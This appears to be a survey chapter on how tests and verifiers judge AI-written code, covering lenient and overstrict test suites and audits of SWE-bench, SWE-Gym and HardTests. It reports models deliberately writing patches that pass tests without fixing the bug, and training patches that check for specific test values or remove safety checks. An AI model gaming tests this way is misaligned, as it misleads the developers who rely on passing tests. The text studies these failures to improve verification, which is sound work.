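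Sometimes a developer can state what makes an output right without knowing the output. A sorting program must return the same numbers it received, in ascending order. A computer can check both conditions for any list, even one that nobody has sorted before. Both are necessary, since a program that always returns an empty list would pass the order check. A compression program can be tested similarly, by compressing a file, decompressing it and comparing the result with the original. But few requirements are so easy to state, and a program that doesn't make files any smaller could still pass this test.

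Speed is also easy to measure, but it has to be checked together with correctness. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which tests agents on long sequences of changes to the same software, uses the reward *r* = *c* · *v* for tasks that ask for faster code. Here *c* is 1 if the outputs are correct and 0 otherwise, and *v* is 1 if the speedup exceeds that of the reference solution and 0 otherwise, so a fast program with wrong outputs gets no reward. The speed can be measured automatically, but the threshold depends on someone having already optimized the code.

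A checker can also create a problem with a known answer. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent must locate damage on a metal plate from ultrasonic signals that pass between twelve sensors. The agent receives signals only from a healthy plate. One automatically written verifier checked that the submitted program returned a point on the plate, and it accepted a placeholder that always returned the centre. Another verifier imitated damage at a chosen point by altering the signals that passed near it, then required an answer within 3 centimetres of that point. It ran this test at three points, each well away from the centre, and rejected the placeholder.

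Such knowledge also helped in an experiment on judging tests. The Qwen Team built an agent that inspects a software task and decides whether its description is clear and whether its tests match the description. They compared its verdicts with people's using the F1 score, which is 100 if the agent approves every good task and no bad ones. The agent scored between 91 and 95 on clarity but only 75 to 81 on whether the tests matched the description. It did best on matching when it could also see the accepted patch, which raised the share of well-matched tasks it recognised from 79% to 87%, although the agent also approved slightly more bad ones.

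### How well models write tests

If nobody supplies this kind of knowledge, a model has to write the tests from the task description. One way to measure the gap in that case is to ask how much the tests improve the data. Let *a* be the share of programs that were correct before filtering. Using the true and false positive rates from earlier, the improvement in purity is

purity − *a* = *a*(1 − *a*)(TPR − FPR) / (*a*·TPR + (1 − *a*)·FPR)

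Filtering programs with tests does not improve the data if the tests accept correct and wrong programs at the same rate, no matter how fast the tests run. If wrong programs pass more often than correct ones, filtering makes the data worse.

Models tend to test ordinary inputs and overlook many boundary cases, which keeps the two rates close together. Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) saw this in *CVeDRL*, where they trained a small model to write tests and rewarded it in proportion to its branch coverage, the share of a program's alternative paths that the tests run. They think the model gained too little from reaching the last few paths, so they changed the reward to rise steeply near full coverage.

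Shi and colleagues also worked out how accurate tests must be before a developer can rely on a vote among them. A model writes *N* programs and *M* sets of tests, and the developer picks the program that passes the most sets. If *q* is the chance that any one program is correct and *q′* is the desired chance of picking a correct one, the probability *p* that a test states the right answer must satisfy

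*p* ≥ (1 + √((2/*M*) ln(*N*(1 − *q*)/(1 − *q′*)))) / (1 + *c*)

where *c* is the average branch coverage. Take ten programs, each with an even chance of being right, and suppose the developer wants to pick a correct one 90% of the time. With ten sets of tests and full coverage, 94% of the tests must be right. With a hundred sets, 64% is enough. But if ten sets cover only half of the branches, the formula asks for more than 100%, so it offers no guarantee at all. The formula also treats the sets as independent, but sets written by one model may share its misreading of the task.

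Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, measured how well agents write tests for real software. A common standard is whether tests reproduce the reported problem. *SWT-Bench* (2024), an earlier benchmark, requires at least one test to fail on the old code and pass after the accepted fix, and no test to fail after it. This involves only one correct patch. Lu and colleagues collected 82,579 patches that coding agents had written for 619 tasks, about 45 correct and 89 wrong ones per task on average. They then ran each agent's tests on all of them:

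| Model behind the agent | Reproduces the problem | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches rejected | Tasks with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.3% | 50.2% | 88.6% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 62.2% | 83.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 66.8% | 85.9% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 40.6% | 80.2% | 6.0% |

The last column gives the share of tasks on which the tests reproduced the problem, accepted every correct patch and rejected every wrong one. The best agent managed this on 9.21% of tasks, though its lead over the two Claude models may be due to chance. Many of its tests were too strict, rejecting half of the correct patches on average.

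The score of 9.21% reflects a very demanding standard, because the average task has more than 130 patches and one wrong verdict is enough to fail it. The researchers also removed the tasks whose problems most agents could reproduce, so the remaining ones are unusually hard. Tests that fall short of this standard can still be useful as a filter. If half of a developer's patches were correct, and these averages held for them, about 81% of the patches kept by GPT-5.6-sol's tests would be correct. Claude Opus 5 has a lower score in the last column, but its tests would do slightly better, at about 83%, and would keep a third more of the correct patches. If only 5% of the patches were correct before filtering, GPT-5.6-sol's tests would raise the share to just 19%.

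Some of the measured errors may not be real mistakes, because Lu and colleagues label a patch correct if it passes the official tests, and those tests sometimes check behavior the task doesn't specify. One task was to fix a bug in Caddy, a web server, which failed to start when its settings listed several default addresses. GPT-5.6-sol's tests ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, so they accepted a patch that counts as wrong. They also required an error message when the list of addresses was empty, so they rejected a patch that counts as correct. The bug report mentions neither the order nor an empty list. A human tester could easily have made the same choices, and the scores don't show how many of the other disagreements are of this kind.

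Lu and colleagues also showed that models can learn to write better tests. They added demonstrations of test writing to the training data of a 30-billion-parameter model, choosing those whose tests best separated correct from wrong patches. The model's share of tasks without errors rose from 1.3% to 3.9%. It also got better at fixing bugs, and its average score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 67.5% to 71.8%. The extra data amounted to 4 billion tokens, so part of the improvement may have come from more practice with code. Still, the result fits the idea that writing a good test and writing a good fix require much of the same understanding. If so, a model that can't solve a task will often be unable to test it well.

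### Verifiers written without an answer to compare with

For SWEPatchTest, agents wrote tests for bugs in existing projects. Zhang and colleagues studied a wider range of tasks, including customer-service conversations and scientific computing. Their system, Veritas, writes a verifier from the task description and the starting files, without access to a reference solution, the official tests or any attempt at the task.

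Zhang and colleagues compared the generated verifiers' verdicts with those of the official verifiers, using Cohen's kappa and counting a missing verdict as a mistake. Agreement was 0.79 on customer-service tasks, 0.72 on SWE-bench Verified, 0.55 on scientific tasks and 0.47 on Terminal-Bench, whose tasks involve working at a command line. Seven ordinary coding agents with the same underlying model scored between −0.04 and 0.39 on Terminal-Bench, partly because they often failed to produce a verifier that ran. These figures probably overstate how well the verifiers work. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, the verifiers judged only the accepted patch, an empty patch and the accepted patch with one line missing, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real attempts may be harder to judge.

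Most mistakes were rejections of correct work. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas correctly rejected an untouched environment 97% of the time and a damaged version of the solution 89% of the time, but it accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Veritas gives the agent nine rules for writing verifiers, such as testing the outcome instead of details that the task leaves open. Without these rules, the agent wrote more checks, which rejected more correct attempts and lowered agreement on the customer-service tasks from 0.79 to 0.25.

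When the researchers audited official verifiers, they mostly found the opposite fault, that the verifiers accepted wrong work. The difference probably arises because the two kinds of verifier are tested on different examples. Someone writing an official verifier normally has a reference solution, so they quickly notice any test that rejects it, but they may have few wrong solutions to try. Veritas has no correct solution to show that a check is too strict, but it has one example of failure, the untouched starting state, and it rewrites any verifier that accepts that state.

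## Test suites that accept wrong programs

A test that is too lenient gives its writer no error message, so a wrong program can pass it unnoticed.

### How a wrong program gets through

Test suites most often accept a wrong program because they omit the inputs on which it fails. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examines ten wrong programs that had passed their tests. One was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed because the tests contained only whole numbers. Another passed because no test used an empty list.

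A test can also use a good input but check too little of the output. If a test of a sorting function checks only the length of the result, any function that returns a list of the right length will pass. Rajan found a real case by corrupting correct outputs of scientific tasks (*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, 2026). One grader checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full marks even after Rajan replaced the locations the task asked for with "not a number".

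Small or random inputs can hide a slow algorithm. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that must add up the distances from every node in a tree to the root. A naive program walks the whole path to the root from each node. If a tree has 100,000 nodes and each new node is attached to a random earlier one, the average path has about a dozen edges, so the program takes roughly a million steps. If the nodes form a single chain, it takes about 5 billion steps and will exceed any normal time limit. Random tests would almost never produce a chain, even with 100,000 nodes.

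In a large project, a patch may also fix the reported bug and break something else. SWE-bench Verified runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, which may not cover everything a model's patch affects. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all the developers' existing tests on patches from three coding tools. On average, 7.8% of the patches that the benchmark had accepted did not pass.

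### Three passing tests and a failing fourth

One task in HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, asks for the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT wrote a program that works like this:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    result = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(result))
```

It passes these three tests:

```python
assert common([4, 3, 2, 8], []) == []
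assert common([5, 3, 2, 8], [3, 2]) == [2, 3]
assert common([4, 3, 2, 8], [3, 2, 4]) == [2, 3, 4]
```

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) added a fourth test, in which both lists are 6, 8 and 1. The answer should be 1, 6, 8, but the program returns 8, 1, 6.

The mistake is in the last line, which turns the sorted list back into a set, and Python sets don't keep their elements in order. The first three tests pass by luck. The standard version of Python stores a small set in eight slots and puts each whole number in the slot given by its remainder after division by eight. The numbers 0 to 7 come out in ascending order, but 8 goes into the first slot and comes out before 1 and 6. All three tests have an 8 in the first list but not in the second, so 8 is never in the result.

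Programmers often judge tests by their line or branch coverage. Here, a single test runs every line, and the function has no branches. Developers can use coverage to find code that no test has run, but not to check whether the tests include the values on which the code fails.

### How researchers found the problem in their benchmarks

While building AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, DeepMind found that wrong programs could pass the tests used to check them. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) report the problem in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*. For each of several datasets, they took 50 problems that one of their models had apparently solved and read one passing solution to each. The share of these solutions that were wrong was 60% in APPS, an earlier collection of problems, 30% in HumanEval, and 62% in the team's own unprocessed contest data. The contest site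 Codeforces doesn't display tests longer than about 400 characters in full, so the largest inputs were missing from the team's data.

To fill the gaps, the team made small random changes to existing inputs and kept a new input only if 30 correct solutions all gave the same output for it. They also removed evaluation problems that still had too few tests. The share of wrong solutions fell to 4%, or two of the 50. But 46% were still wrong or too slow, probably because small changes to a short input don't produce a long one. This dataset became CodeContests, and NVIDIA later used its tests to filter solutions for OpenCodeReasoning.

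A year later, Liu and colleagues strengthened HumanEval with a system called EvalPlus. They asked ChatGPT for about 30 difficult inputs per task, altered these automatically to make many more, and ran the reference solution to get the expected outputs. The average number of tests per task rose from under 10 to 764. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, which means that about one in seven of its passing solutions was wrong. Two open models that had scored no higher than ChatGPT on the original tests outscored it on the new ones. Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of the 164 reference solutions. One, a date checker, rejected the last day of 1999, and none of the original tests had exposed the error.

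Running 764 tests is slow, so the team tried several ways of choosing a small subset that would catch nearly as many mistakes. With just enough tests to match the full set's branch coverage, GPT-4 still scored 86.0%, so most of its wrong solutions passed. Choosing tests that caught artificial bugs, such as a "<" changed to "≤", lowered the score to 82.9%. Choosing tests that had caught mistakes by other models lowered it to 78.7%, with an average of 14 tests per task. Models evidently make similar mistakes, and a developer with a collection of wrong programs can choose much better tests than one who only measures coverage.

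### HardTests

He and colleagues apply a related idea to contest problems. Their dataset, HardTests, contains 26,600 problems with tests that a model helped to write. The inputs come from up to three of four sources:

- The model writes ten small inputs directly, imitating the examples in the problem.
- The model writes a program that generates random inputs within the limits the problem allows.
- If the answer must be one of a few values, such as yes or no, the model instead writes a separate generator for each value, so that the tests don't nearly all have the same answer.
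- The model describes several flawed solutions, thinks of situations in which they would fail or run too long, and writes generators for those situations.

A program that generates random trees can easily produce one with 100,000 nodes, whereas a model writing out the tree itself would probably make mistakes. Another model-written program removes inputs that break the problem's rules. For the outputs, He and colleagues run up to eight solutions written by people, require two of them to agree on more than 90% of the inputs, and keep only the inputs on which those two agree. About a quarter of the problems have more than one acceptable output, such as a set whose elements can be listed in any order. For those, the model also writes a function that checks whether two outputs are equivalent.

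The team measured the tests' *precision* (called purity earlier) and *recall* (the true positive rate). They used the contest sites' verdicts or official tests to decide which programs were correct, and counted programs that were too slow as wrong. The table gives precision, then recall, as percentages averaged over four difficulty levels. TACO is another collection of programming problems.

| Who wrote the programs | TACO | CodeContests | HardTests |
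|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.0 / 79.0 | 51.6 / 86.0 | 79.2 / 91.7 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 / 75.4 | 84.7 / 89.0 | 93.2 / 96.5 |
| People | 81.5 / 80.8 | 77.9 / 86.3 | 79.1 / 93.0 |

HardTests did better than both older suites on programs written by models. On programs written by people, its precision was slightly below TACO's, but it rejected far fewer correct programs. He et al. think the advantage is larger for weak models because weak models more often write programs that produce the right output but run too slowly. Time limits accounted for 30% of failures among the models' programs and 15% among people's.

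The precision of the same tests varies so much between rows partly because more of GPT-4o's programs are correct before filtering. Problem difficulty has a similar effect. On the hardest problems, 18% of the small Qwen model's programs that passed TACO's tests were correct, as were 11% of those that passed CodeContests' tests. With HardTests, the figure rose to 56%, so 44% of the accepted programs were still wrong.

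Most of the improvement came from the generators. With only the inputs the model wrote directly, average precision for the small Qwen model was 42%, worse than with either older suite. Adding the random generators raised it to 65%, and adding the ones aimed at flawed solutions raised it to 79%. Recall stayed near 92% throughout, probably because the outputs came from accepted programs written by people. The method therefore needs existing correct solutions, and about a third of the problems the team had collected came without any.

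### Rajan's audit of software tasks

HardTests benefits from precise problem statements and a contest site that can settle disputes, but tasks built from real software usually have neither. Rajan's audit (November 2026 version) measures how often the tests for such tasks accept wrong patches. It began with 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, a model tried to write up to three patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. The model could see the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference solution.

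An attacking model sometimes submits the correct fix, so after running these patches, Rajan compared each one that passed with the reference solution, first by text and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs chosen by another model. Claude Sonnet 4 passed the tests on 14 tasks, but on three of them its only passing patches were effectively the reference solution. On the other 11, or 22.4% of the 49 tasks, the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, this rate averaged 57.8% over three runs.

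| Attacking model | Behaves differently from the reference | Differs on a case the issue states |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing the reference | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests were the same in every row, but the rate changes because it counts the wrong patches that somebody found, and a better programmer with more information finds more. More attempts also find more. Each of the three runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 28 or 29 tasks, but at least one run succeeded on 35. A low rate could therefore mean that the tests are good or that the attacker is weak.

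The last row may be the closest to reinforcement learning, since a model in training doesn't see the reference solution. But such a model can make far more than three attempts at a task, and it isn't normally told to avoid the real solution. When Rajan withheld the reference, 31% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's passing patches were still the reference fix. Repairing a small bug may be the shortest way to pass the tests, although the model could also have remembered the fixes from its training data.

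Rajan also asked whether weak tests raise benchmark scores. Across 134 published sets of results, coding systems solved the 28 tasks from the first Claude Sonnet 5.5 run 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. But the attacker could pass the tests on only 32 tasks, including those 28, so most of the gap probably reflects how easy those tests are to pass. When Rajan combined the three runs and adjusted for this, a modest difference remained.

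### From possible mistakes to actual ones

The attack shows what the tests would accept from a model trying to exploit them. To study ordinary attempts, Rajan used SWE-smith, which makes tasks by inserting bugs into working code. Its developers had released 5,016 agent trajectories used to train a coding model, each kept because its patch passed the tests. Rajan compared 873 of these patches with the original code, taking one trajectory per task and excluding patches identical to the original.

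Of the 873 patches, 60.7% behaved differently from the original code on at least one input, and 19.4% did so on a case that the issue describes. A model reviewed the 169 patches in the second group and judged 60 wrong, 91 harmless and 18 unclear, so about 6.9% of all the patches were wrong fixes that passed the tests. Some of these fixed only part of the problem, a few checked for the specific values used in the tests, and others removed a safety check. A second model reviewed the same 169 without seeing the first verdicts. It agreed on 56 of the 60 and called 32 others wrong. Both models therefore judged 6.4% of all the patches wrong, and at least one model judged 10.5% wrong.

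The large drop from 60.7% to 6.9% occurs because a reference solution is only one way to satisfy a request. Two correct programs may return results in a different order, format them differently or draw different random numbers. The reference may also include changes that nobody asked for. In 15 of the harmless cases, the model's patch followed the issue more closely than the original code did. As with the two medians, someone has to read the request to decide whether either program is wrong.

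Wang and colleagues had a model write tests that would pass on one patch and fail on another, and found that 29.6% of the patches accepted by the test suite behaved differently from the reference. Human reviewers inspected 77 of these and judged 28.6% certainly wrong. After including patches that failed the developers' other tests, they estimated that about 11% of accepted patches were wrong. A study of the SWE-Gym training set put the share at 26.1%.

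Estimates vary even more on recent benchmarks. *TestJack* (2026) describes a system that writes new tests from a task's stated requirements, keeps those that the reference solution passes and reviews every failure. The system rejected 34.4% of 4,487 passing attempts across five benchmarks. On one of them, DeepSWE, it rejected 43.5% of passing attempts, according to Rajan, whose own audit confirmed only 12 wrong patches among 1,344, or 0.9%. Before review, 40% of the 1,344 had differed from the reference solution on a stated requirement. The two audits used different models and attempts, but much of the gap may come from how they decide which differences make a patch wrong. Rajan required three model verdicts against a patch and calls the result a lower bound.

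Rajan's figures need some caution for other reasons. The 49 tasks come from only two of the benchmark's twelve projects, and a single author carried out the audit. Models from one family wrote the attacks and the comparison inputs and did the reviewing. Rajan read the passing patches from Claude Sonnet 4 and put the rate at 16.3% instead of 22.4%, but no person labelled the training trajectories or the later patches. The comparisons may have missed differences, since two programs can match on a dozen inputs without being equivalent. When Rajan repeated the exercise on other training data, 5.4% of 485 patches from R2E-Gym and 2.3% of 384 from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces were wrong, so the 6.9% shouldn't be taken as typical.

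### Repairing the tests

An obvious response to a wrong patch is to add a test that rejects it. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write such tests for the tasks that scored poorly in the audit, and first ran each test on the reference solution. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference solution. Some imported a module from the wrong place, and one asserted the opposite of the function's documented behavior. If a developer had added these tests without running them, no correct solution could have passed.

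Having a model read the tests is a poor substitute for running them. Rajan used a model to predict whether each new test would block the wrong patch it was meant for. Of the 61 positive predictions that could be checked by running the tests, 30 were wrong. In one version of the experiment, the model classified seven of eight tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

The results were much better when Rajan kept only tests that passed on the reference and failed on the wrong patch. A wider search of the SWE-smith data found 324 wrong patches, and this method produced a working test for 290 of them. But each test targets a mistake that was already known. SWE-bench Pro V2's maintainers had repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks, yet Claude Sonnet 5.5 still found wrong patches that passed the tests on 23 of the 100 tasks Rajan sampled.

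### Why more attempts don't help

If a model rarely solves a problem, a developer can let it try many times and keep a solution that passes its tests. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) encouraged this approach by showing that the share of problems a model solves at least once keeps growing with the number of attempts. On a set of mathematics problems, it grew from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. But over the same range, the better of two common methods for picking out the right answer, a majority vote and a learned reward model, raised final accuracy only from 40.5% to 41.4%. For code, tests seemed to offer a better way to pick out correct solutions.

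Stroebl and colleagues point out that when tests accept some wrong programs, repeated attempts can raise accuracy only up to a limit, because extra samples don't increase the share of passing programs that are correct. If 10% of a model's attempts at a task are correct and another 5% are wrong but pass the tests, that limit is about 67%. A stronger model that is right 70% of the time on its first attempt would do better than the weaker one with unlimited attempts.

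The researchers tested this by sampling at least 200 programs per HumanEval task from most of their models. They used the original tests to select programs and the EvalPlus tests to determine which were correct. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong, and several of these models couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o no matter how many attempts they made. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests.

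Extra attempts can make results worse when a wrong program does harm. Easy tasks pass within a few attempts, so later passes come mostly from hard tasks, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. When Stroebl and colleagues weighted the harm of a wrong program at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared. When they weighted the harm heavily enough, the best number was zero. At lower weights, some models benefited from many more attempts because their share of wrong programs grew slowly. HumanEval's tasks are short and the models are from 2024 or earlier, so the exact numbers won't carry over to current coding agents.

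The ceiling depends only on how often correct and wrong programs pass, not on the model's age or the length of the task. In the example above, if better tests cut the share of attempts that are wrong but still pass from 5% to 0.5%, the ceiling would rise from 67% to 95%.

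## Tests that demand what the task never stated

Tests can also reject correct programs. When a task comes from a real software project, this often happens because the tests check something the task description never mentions.

### From a bug report to a task

SWE-bench, released in 2023, set the pattern for building tasks from merged pull requests. A script searches the pull requests for references to an issue, such as "Fixes #18212", and the text of the issue becomes the prompt. The model never sees the tests. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) describes SWE-Gym, a training set of 2,438 tasks built in much the same way from 11 Python projects.

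The script relies on the issue and the pull request describing the same change. In *PAIChecker*, Wang, Xu and He (2026) compared the two by hand for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found a mismatch in 13.6%. Some pull requests fixed several issues, and some were faulty. In other cases, people settled important details in a later discussion that the model isn't shown. One pull request to DVC, a tool for managing data, accidentally cited one issue but fixed another.

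A task is usually admitted only if the original code fails the tests and the reference solution passes them. This check shows that the task can be solved, but not that other correct solutions would pass.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user wanted its diagram generator to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The programmer who made the change wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the new tests import it by name:

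```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The issue never mentions `get_annotation`. If a model makes the generator read type hints but doesn't write a function with that name, the tests can't import it and the patch fails.

| Program | Reads type hints | Result of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | No | Fail |
| Reference solution | Yes | Pass |
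| Correct patch without `get_annotation` | Yes | Fail |

The admission check runs only one correct program, the reference solution, so it never runs a program like the last one. The reference solution is the correct program least likely to expose the problem, because its author usually wrote the tests to go with it. Even a test that only imported `get_annotation` would pass the check.

Other tests require a particular text or value. In one task from the astronomy library Astropy, the issue calls for an error that names the missing columns, but the test accepts only one exact sentence. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a task from the web framework Django in which a date field crashed when somebody submitted an enormous year. The test requires the repaired field to return the string "0-0-0". A patch that returns the submitted value, as the field already did for other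 invalid dates, also stops the crash but fails the test.

Some tests check for bugs that the task doesn't describe. One pull request to SymPy, an algebra library, fixed three bugs in the same function, but the task based on it describes only one. OpenAI found that models often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

These tests can make sense for the project they come from, because maintainers who have chosen an error message may want to know if a later change alters it. But a model given only the issue has no reliable way to produce the same message.

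### Why contest problems are different

A contest problem normally states which inputs are allowed and which outputs are correct, even if there are several. *AutoCode* (2025) gives the example of a problem that asks for any valid path in a graph, where a program called a checker has to verify the contestant's path.

Contest tests can reject correct programs. The training set CodeContests has no checkers, which are programs that accept any valid answer when a problem has several. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also found that some of the set's test inputs break the rules in the problem statement. Even the organisers of the 2007 world finals of the ICPC, a university programming contest, used an incorrect test. But people can usually settle a dispute over a test by reading the problem statement.

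The name `get_annotation` doesn't appear in the Pylint issue. A test that checks something the issue leaves out isn't necessarily unfair, because the rest of the project sometimes supplies the missing detail, for example when all its existing errors follow the same format. Somebody has to decide whether a competent programmer could have worked out what the test requires.

### The SWE-Gym audit

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, made this decision for most of SWE-Gym with two models from different companies, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. After removing duplicates and unusable tasks, they had 2,265 left. The audit worked like this:

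1. Both models read every assertion (a single check within a test) that the original code fails and the reference solution passes. They also saw the issue, the reference solution and the relevant code, but not how often any model had solved the task.
2. If either model thought that an assertion might reject a correct patch, each model wrote a *witness*, a patch that follows the issue but differs from the reference solution in the suspicious detail.
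3. The models ran the tests on their witnesses.
4. A task counted as faulty if such an assertion rejected a witness that its author considered a reasonable reading of the issue.

The models reviewed each other's witnesses and debated the result on 374 tasks, mostly because they had disagreed or been unsure. This cleared 171 of the tasks.

Of the 2,001 tasks whose assertions the models judged, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejected a reasonable fix. Both models upheld 963 of these verdicts, and only one upheld the other 128. About half of the faulty tasks tested behaviour that the issue doesn't ask for. Tests requiring unstated function names or other interfaces, exact strings, and arbitrary design choices each appeared in about a fifth of them, and some tasks had more than one fault.

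Running the witness patches gives stronger evidence than a model's opinion of a test, because it proves that the tests reject them. Of the witnesses, 98.3% also passed every regression test. But running a patch can't show that it is a reasonable answer to the issue. The models decided that, and in most cases each judged only the witness it had written.

Two of the researchers therefore checked a sample by hand, without knowing the models' verdicts. The sample included 45 assertions that the models had flagged, and for 33 of them both researchers agreed that neither the issue nor the project determined what the assertion checks. It also included 30 assertions from tasks the audit had kept, of which one researcher judged three to be undetermined in this way and the other judged one. If people rejected the same share of all the models' flags, the 55% would fall to roughly 40%, though the sample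 is too small and too selective to correct the figure. The audit seems to have missed few faulty tasks. When the researchers put 79 randomly chosen cleared tasks through the full procedure, they found faults in two.

Some cases may have no clear answer. In a task from MONAI, a library for medical imaging, the issue describes a function that adds a dimension to arrays that should have none. It names the cause and demonstrates it with the integer 2. The test also passes an integer to the function. One model judged that this went beyond an issue about arrays, and the other judged that a patch that failed on integers hadn't fixed the cause. Both readings seem defensible, and the researchers removed the task after trying to repair it.

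### Unsolved tasks and missing requirements

Developers commonly let the model they want to train attempt each task several times and drop the tasks it never solves, on the assumption that these are too hard. Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption by giving Qwen3.5-9B eight attempts at each of 512 tasks drawn from SWE-Gym, all of which the model failed at least once. The audit had removed 74% of the tasks that the model never solved and 20% of those it sometimes solved, because they had serious faults.

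The models that audited the tests hadn't seen these results, so they couldn't have used failure as a clue. The gap also appears in the human labels made for *PAIChecker*, where 61% of never-solved tasks and 21% of sometimes-solved tasks were marked as mismatched. It remains among tasks with a single new test (62% and 12%), so it isn't only because tasks with more tests have more chances to contain a faulty one.

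The researchers then tried to repair faulty tasks by adding the missing requirement to the description. One task came from Moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services. According to the issue, removing a nonexistent permission should raise an error, but the test also requires the message "No policy is associated with the given resource." The model failed all eight attempts at this task. After the researchers added the message to the description, it succeeded in seven of eight.

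Across 154 repaired tasks, the average number of successes rose by 2.1 out of eight. It didn't change on 92 unaltered tasks that the researchers measured again, so luck can't easily explain the rise. But some of the added sentences also help the model find the solution. A repair to a DVC task had to name the function that the test calls, which tells the model where the fix belongs. On that task too, successes rose from zero to seven. The average also leaves out failed repairs, and only 184 of 588 attempts passed all the checks.

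When a test depends on how the reference solution is written, stating that requirement in the task can give the solution away. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, discarded such tasks for this reason. In all, they repaired 119 tasks with unstated requirements and removed 22.

### Training on audited tasks

To see whether these faults matter for training, Zhang and colleagues trained the 9-billion-parameter model on sets of 512 tasks. One set contained original SWE-Gym tasks, and another contained audited tasks that the model found about equally hard. A third set consisted of the original tasks with the never-solved ones replaced by tasks that the model sometimes solved. The last added new tests to the audited tasks. The team ran each experiment three times and measured the average percentage of tasks solved on two benchmarks, which came from other projects:

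| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Original, without never-solved tasks | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited | 62.6 | 56.2 |
| Audited, with new tests | 62.6 | 57.3 |

The audited tasks gave better results than the original ones by 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 on SWE-bench Pro. The gains were modest, and on each benchmark the worst run with audited tasks scored lower than the best run with original ones. When the researchers averaged the two benchmarks, though, every run with audited tasks scored higher than every run with original ones.

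The comparison may understate how much an audit would help with raw data, because the researchers had already cleaned the original tasks. They had removed vague descriptions and limited never-solved tasks to 15% of the set, compared with 54% in the pool they drew from. The experiment also provides little evidence on whether repairs help, since only 42 of the 512 audited tasks had a new description. Most of the difference between the sets came from removing and replacing tasks.

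Dropping the never-solved tasks gave no such gain. The team used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from a task only when the model's attempts at it get different rewards. A task that the model always fails therefore wastes computing power but teaches it almost nothing. The original set contained 57 faulty tasks that the model had never solved before training and 85 that it had sometimes solved. Dropping the never-solved tasks removes the 57, which supplied less than 1% of the groups of attempts that the model could learn from, but keeps all 85 of the others, which supplied almost a fifth.

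In one task from the data library pandas, the issue asks for a warning that a certain way of reading data will soon stop working, but the test requires the project's exact wording. In one group of eight attempts, every patch added a warning. Two used the project's wording and passed, while four others failed only because of their wording. Training then favoured the two that passed, although those four also did what the issue asked.

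Zhang and colleagues also looked for wrong patches that passed the tests. They counted a patch as wrong only if both models labelled it wrong and a script showed that it changed behaviour the reference solution left unchanged. By this rule, 26.1% of 1,854 passing patches on the audited tasks were wrong. Both models labelled about 37% correct, and the remaining 37% were uncertain. Two people checked 15 of the patches counted as wrong, and one agreed on 10 and the other on 12. The 26.1% share is much higher than the 2% to 7% that Rajan confirmed in other training sets, but Rajan looked at cases that the issue describes, while Zhang and colleagues counted changes to existing behaviour.

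The team turned some of these mistakes into 493 new tests, which covered 143 of the 512 tasks and caught about a quarter of the wrong patches. Training with them made no clear difference to benchmark scores (last two rows of the table), which changed by −0.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and +1.1 on SWE-bench Pro, well within the variation between runs. The model also barely learned to avoid the mistakes. In two runs, it passed the new tests only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than a model trained without them. The benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong patches, so the model could have improved without its scores rising.

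*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. The team had a model audit 17,861 tasks that had passed the usual admission check, and it found 5,351 on which a plausible but wrong patch earned the full reward. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 4,889 of these tasks with stronger tests. After 200 training steps it solved 59.1% of SWE-bench Verified, while a model trained on the same tasks with the old tests never scored above 55.5% in 350 steps. A larger effect is unsurprising here, because the new tests covered every task and the team had chosen the tasks for their weak tests. However, the comparison used only one run for each set of tests, and in the SWE-Gym study repeated runs on the same data often differed by several points.

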